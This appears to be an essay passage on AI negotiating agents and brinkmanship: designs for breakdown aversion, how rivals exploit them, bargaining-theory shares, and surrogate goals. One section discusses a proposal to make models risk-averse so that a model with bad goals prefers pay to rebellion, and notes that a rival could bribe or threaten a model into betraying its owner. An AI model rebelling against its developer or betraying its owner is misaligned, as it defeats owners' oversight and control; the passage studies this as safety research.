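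Protecting outsiders directly avoids this problem if the bargainers ignore harm to them. Suppose food reserves cut E from 90 to 45. Outsiders' average loss would halve, because neither side would have a new reason to hold out. But if each side had to pay for all the harm to outsiders, the reserves would also reduce what each side would lose in a disaster. Both would hold out longer, and outsiders' average loss before compensation would fall only from 0.45 to 0.41.

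### When accepting breakdown protects outsiders

A willingness to accept breakdown can also protect outsiders by deterring an aggressor. Suppose a criminal group threatens to shut down a city's water supply unless the water company pays. The group gains 1 if the company pays. If the company refuses, the group attacks and loses 4 on average, because the police may catch it. The demand is worthwhile for the group only if the chance of refusal is below 20%. A company known to refuse more often than that should face no demands from this group, and its customers would keep their water.

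A company that weighed its customers' losses only after receiving a demand would struggle to maintain a reputation for refusing, because paying would then look better. Whether refusing is better for customers in the long run depends on how well it deters demands. Suppose a company that always pays receives ten demands a year, and each payment adds 0.5 to customers' bills, for a total of 5 a year. If a company that always refuses still receives a demand every 50 years, and customers lose 90 in each resulting attack, they lose an average of 1.8 a year. If it receives a demand every ten years, they lose an average of 9 a year and would be better off if it paid.

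Making both sides liable for the harm could weaken deterrence. If a company had to pay 90 after refusing a demand, criminals would be less likely to believe that it would refuse. A court could avoid this by charging only the side that made the threat, but in many disputes, as in the Cuban crisis, it is unclear which side that is. Two AI agents both instructed never to give in to threats could each regard the other as the aggressor.

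## Making AI negotiators avoid breakdown, and what it costs them

An owner who fears disaster can design an agent with breakdown aversion, a reluctance to accept the risk of breakdown. There are at least four ways to do this: give the agent a utility function that flattens as resources grow, subtract a penalty from its score if bargaining breaks down, cap the risk it may accept, or make it plan further ahead. With the usual payoffs of 0 for disaster, 1 for conceding and 2 for prevailing, all four make the agent concede sooner. But their effects differ when the stakes change, and a rival can exploit this.

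### Four designs and their weaknesses

The table shows the risk of disaster that each agent tolerates. A small dispute has payoffs of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and a large one 0, 10 and 20.

| Design | Small dispute | Usual payoffs | Large dispute | Usual payoffs, with 100 other units that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, for comparison | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Square-root utility | 29% | 29% | 29% | 49.9% |
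| Exponential utility | 48% | 27% | 0.005% | 27% |
| Penalty of 1.41 units for breakdown | 6% | 29% | 47% | 29% |
| Cap of 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Long horizon, with a future worth 9 units | 1% | 9% | 34% | 9% |

Outside wealth again makes the square-root agent almost risk-neutral. Exponential utility avoids this problem by giving wealth w the utility 1 − e^(−αw), where α sets how sharply the curve bends. If the three payoffs are evenly spaced, s apart, the tolerated risk is 1/(1 + e^(αs)), whatever else the agent owns. The table uses an α of 1 per unit. This agent takes risks readily in small disputes but is extremely cautious in large ones, so a rival would benefit from combining many small disputes into one.

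The penalty has the opposite weakness of mattering less as the stakes grow, so a rival should split a large demand into small ones. It can also make the agent sign a deal that is worse for its owner than no deal. If the owner could get 0.5 elsewhere and the penalty is 0.2, the agent will settle for as little as 0.3. A concave utility function never causes this, because the agent still prefers more money to less when both are certain. The developer could avoid the problem by penalising only disasters, not every failure to agree.

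A cap is the easiest design to exploit if the rival knows about it. The rival only has to hold out until the accumulated risk reaches 10%, and with the usual payoffs a risk-neutral rival would accept up to 50% to win. The capped agent can't win such a contest, so it should concede at once. Keeping the cap secret helps, but rivals can learn something about it from each concession. A rival could also exaggerate the danger to make the agent quit early. The cap also has to include risk the agent has already survived, or many small steps could add up to far more than 10%.

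Giving the agent a longer horizon works like adding a penalty equal to the future income that a disaster would destroy. The owner really would lose that income, so the agent has no reason to accept deals that its owner would reject. But a rival with little future income to lose can threaten to end a long relationship.

If failure to agree brings only delay, patience makes an agent stronger. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which the two sides take turns making offers. In the standard version, the side that proposes first gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) of the prize, where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ is its rival's. The first proposer gets 53% if both discount factors are 0.9, and 92% if its own rises to 0.99.

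### What caution costs at the bargaining table

The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' utility gains, gives a simple estimate of how much a negotiator gives up by being cautious. Suppose two sides divide 1 unit and get nothing if they disagree. If both are risk-neutral and one receives x, the product is x(1 − x), which is highest when x is 1/2.

Now suppose that the second side has square-root utility. The product becomes

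x√(1 − x).

The cautious proposer in the one-offer example maximised the same expression, which is highest when x is 2/3. The risk-neutral side therefore gets 2/3 and the cautious side gets 1/3, a third less than the 1/2 it would get if it were also risk-neutral. If both sides have square-root utility, the product is √x × √(1 − x), which is highest when x is 1/2, so the two sides again split equally.

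Zeuthen's account of concessions explains why the cautious side does worse. Suppose the cautious side proposes an equal split while the risk-neutral side demands 0.6 of the total. The risk-neutral side would risk up to a 17% chance of breakdown rather than accept 0.5. The cautious side would risk only up to 11% rather than accept 0.4, so it makes the next concession.

The size of the loss depends on the bargaining theory. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the best result it could have hoped for, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* finds that it is better for the cautious side, leaving it 38%. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues for the relative utilitarian solution, which maximises the sum of the two utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1. Here that means maximising x + √(1 − x), which leaves the cautious side only 25%. The Nash solution seems the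 most relevant to brinkmanship because, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out, it also results from bargaining models in which every delay carries a small risk of breakdown.

With exponential utility, the loss grows with the size of the deal. If α is 0.01 per dollar and the rival is risk-neutral, the agent's Nash share is $44 of $100, $218 of $1,000, and only about $921 of $1 million. No owner would knowingly send such an agent to negotiate a large contract. If the square-root agent has 100 other units, both its loss and its caution almost disappear.

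### Why each developer wants the other's agent to be cautious

In the Nash calculation, a developer always does better with a risk-neutral agent. It gets 1/2 instead of 1/3 against a risk-neutral rival, and 2/3 instead of 1/2 against a cautious one. If both developers choose risk-neutral agents, they still get 1/2 each, because the Nash solution assumes that the sides always agree.

The war of attrition includes the chance of disaster. The table uses the usual payoffs and assumes that each side knows the other's attitude to risk. In the unequal case, as before, each side has a 1% chance of never conceding.

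| First agent | Second agent | First agent's average payoff | Second agent's average payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Risk-neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33% |
| Square-root | Risk-neutral | 1.02 | 1.93 | 1.5% |
| Square-root | Square-root | 1.24 | 1.24 | 17% |

Choosing an agent is now a game of Chicken. Each developer would most like only the other's agent to be cautious, and both do worst if neither agent is. A developer certain to face a risk-neutral agent loses nothing by choosing a cautious one, because two risk-neutral agents gain nothing on average from fighting. But a risk-neutral agent is the better choice if the rival is more than about 3% likely to choose a cautious one.

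The developers could agree to give both agents square-root utility, and each side would then average 1.24. But if one developer secretly uses a risk-neutral agent instead, that agent does best by never conceding, because the other agent still concedes at the pace that suits a cautious opponent. The side that cheats then averages 1.41 and the other side 0.71, and the chance of disaster rises from 17% to 29%.

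An agreement needs a penalty for cheating as well as a way to detect it. If the honest side learned that it faced a risk-neutral agent and only adjusted its bargaining, it would nearly always give way at once, and the cheat's average would rise to 1.93. The penalty could be a forfeited deposit or a right for the other side to change its agent too. The agreement also has to specify the utility function and the resource, since two agents that both count as cautious may not be equally cautious. If one side values money x at x^0.6 and the other at x^0.5, the bolder side's Nash share is 55%.

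### When a rival cannot see the caution

A cautious agent has an incentive to appear bold when it bargains over a price. *Nash Equilibria in Optimal Reinsurance Bargaining* (2019) studies insurers whose terms depend on the risk aversion each side declares, which gives both sides a reason to misstate it. In the Nash example, an agent with square-root utility that passed for risk-neutral would get 1/2 instead of 1/3. Rivals would therefore have little reason to believe what an agent claimed about its own risk aversion.

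Caution can still prevent disasters when opponents can't detect it. Suppose half of all agents are cautious, with square-root utility, the rest are risk-neutral, and nobody can tell them apart. In the war of attrition, the cautious agents concede first, and the chance of disaster averages about 20%, compared with 33% if all agents were risk-neutral. The cautious agents get an average payoff of 1.14 and the others get 1.26. Both do better than in the all-risk-neutral case, but any developer with a cautious agent could still gain by switching to a risk-neutral one.

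A shared standard would need a test of how agents behave. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes test items for risk aversion in several settings, including negotiating, scheduling and financial advice. An inspector could use items like these to compare agents from different developers. But an agent might pass the test in one configuration and bargain in another. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a model whose risk level the user can set at run time. An inspector would have to test the model beforehand and also check its risk setting during the negotiation.

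### Training models to be risk-averse over resources

The fullest proposal for risk-averse AI, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), aims to prevent rebellion rather than failed negotiations. It suggests training models to value each additional dollar or unit of computing power less than the last, so that a model with bad goals would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. It recommends exponential utility and uses a risk-aversion coefficient (α) of 0.01 per dollar as an example. A model with that coefficient would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

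One reason for recommending exponential utility is that the model's choices would not depend on how much it already had. Another is that an agent with exponential utility that refuses each of several independent gambles also refuses the whole set. Some other risk-averse agents refuse a single gamble but accept a long series of them, or accept one that many copies will also face. This difference would matter for an agent whose copies bargain thousands of times a year.

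The proposal concerns the model's own resources, not its owner's, so it would not by itself produce a cautious negotiator. Forethought points out that an owner could pay a risk-averse model in a way that makes it risk-neutral about the owner's wealth, much as hedge funds structure traders' bonuses. An owner who wanted to avoid breakdown would instead have to make the model's pay fall sharply after one.

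A model that small payments can motivate might also be cheap for a rival to bribe. Forethought replies that the model would trust its developer's offers more than an outsider's, and that a larger bribe could not make up for the difference. Threats are harder to dismiss. A rival might threaten to destroy everything the model owned unless it betrayed its owner. The threat would work only if the model believed the rival could tell whether it had obeyed, and the owner can usually watch the model more closely than the rival can.

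*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that a model trained on gambles with small sums also became more cautious with astronomically large ones. It chose the safe option 2.45% of the time before training and about 65% of the time after training on worked examples.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained four models to act like a character who describes itself as risk-averse. The training worked much better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models. The larger Gemma model became too cautious, refusing gambles it should have accepted in every test close to the intended threshold. Caution also carried over only weakly to choices about another person's money, which is what a negotiator usually handles. All four models also came to favor immediate rewards more, which could undo the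 effect of a longer planning horizon.

These experiments tested choices between gambles, with no opponent. No published experiment appears to have trained negotiating agents to avoid breakdown and then measured both how often talks failed and how much the agents gave away. The closest studies mostly use prompts instead of training. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), GPT-4o agents told to be disagreeable moved from their opening offer in 90% of runs but accepted a deal in only 1%. *AgreeMate* (2024) found that aggressive agents got better terms and passive ones had smoother negotiations, which is consistent with caution leading to worse terms.

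Prompts can also produce the wrong kind of caution. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) told models to be risk-averse in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders in these auctions should bid what the item is worth to them, whatever their attitude to risk. The models already bid 2.67 too little on average, and the instruction increased the shortfall to 4.71. A negotiator with a similar instruction might lower its demands even when this would not help prevent a breakdown.

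### The case for a firm negotiator

A reputation for avoiding breakdown encourages demands. In the earlier water-supply example, demands were worthwhile for the criminals only if the company refused less than 20% of the time. A more cautious agent could lower the company's refusal rate below that level. Each demand would then be less likely to end in an attack, but the company might face many more demands.

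Making both sides cautious may also be less safe than making only one cautious. In the table of agents above, the chance of disaster is 17% when both are cautious and 1.5% when only one is. This is a real objection to a standard that makes all agents alike, though the 1.5% is sensitive to the model's assumptions.

An imbalance may not last, however, because the same side would lose almost every dispute and its owner would eventually want a bolder agent. If the owner got one, the chance of disaster would be 33%. Both sides would do better to toss a coin to decide who yields, if they could commit to honouring the result. Each would average 1.5, with no risk of disaster.

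### Making a failed threat harmless

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent but does not really care about. Threats can then target that goal instead of something valuable. The aim is to reduce the harm from failed threats without making the agent easier or harder to coerce. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017.

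For example, the water company could design its agent to treat the criminals burning some of their own money as being as bad as an attack on the water supply. The criminals could then threaten to burn as much money as an attack would cost them. If the agent gives in 90% of the time, the criminals get paid as often as before. In the other 10% of cases, they burn their money and the customers keep their water.

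A surrogate goal leaves the owner with less to lose, but unlike the missile defences in the earlier models, it does not encourage the protected side to hold out longer. The agent is as averse to breakdown as before, so it concedes just as often.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat of equal cost. In one, a fraudulent company threatens either to spread rumours about a restaurant or to burn the money that the rumours would have cost. They wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

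A simple prompt did poorly at making models respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. Further training worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model identifies a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and responds to the translation in a separate conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This procedure had the fewest side effects. When money was about to burn for reasons unrelated to a threat, it changed the models' choices by only about 1–5%.

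The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow a simple prompt better. The experiment also tested only the target of the threat. It did not test whether anyone would choose to threaten the surrogate.

For that to happen, the threatener must believe that the agent cares equally about both threats, and the surrogate threat must be no harder to carry out. Even then, the threatener has no reason to switch to the surrogate. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this would cause extra harm if the threatener didn't understand the arrangement and made an ordinary threat anyway.

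The owner's incentives are a more serious problem. Once failed threats are harmless, the owner would like the agent to refuse more often. A threatener who expects this will go back to threatening the water supply, so the owner has to commit to keeping the agent as willing to concede as before. Threats might also become more common if people who would never attack a water supply were willing to burn money.

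Brinkmanship is especially difficult because part of the danger comes from accidents. Two agents could agree to treat burning money as if it were a war, and spin Schelling's roulette wheel to decide whether to burn it, but if real warships are still manoeuvring near each other, a collision can start a real war.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off as it would have been, whatever their original strategies. DiGiovanni argues in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that such changes can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring the sides to agree on what is fair.

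*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers agents that can read each other's code. The agents work out what their strategies would lead to and renegotiate if the result is wasteful. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each can then secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In Chicken with the usual payoffs, that lowest payoff is the 1 unit a driver gets by yielding, so the agents would replace a crash worth 0 to each with an outcome worth 1 to each.

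The improvement is smaller if the agents change their behaviour in response. When a crash is no worse than yielding, a driver never does worse by holding course. Both might then hold course every time and get 1 each, the same average as two risk-neutral bargainers in the war of attrition. People outside the bargain would still benefit, because they would no longer face a 33% chance of disaster.

DiGiovanni also warns that AI systems or the people in charge of them might make commitments that rule out such improvements. Suppose two developers each lock an agent into demanding 60% of a prize before either can check what the other has done. The demands are incompatible, and the agents can avoid a breakdown only if at least one commitment left room to renegotiate.
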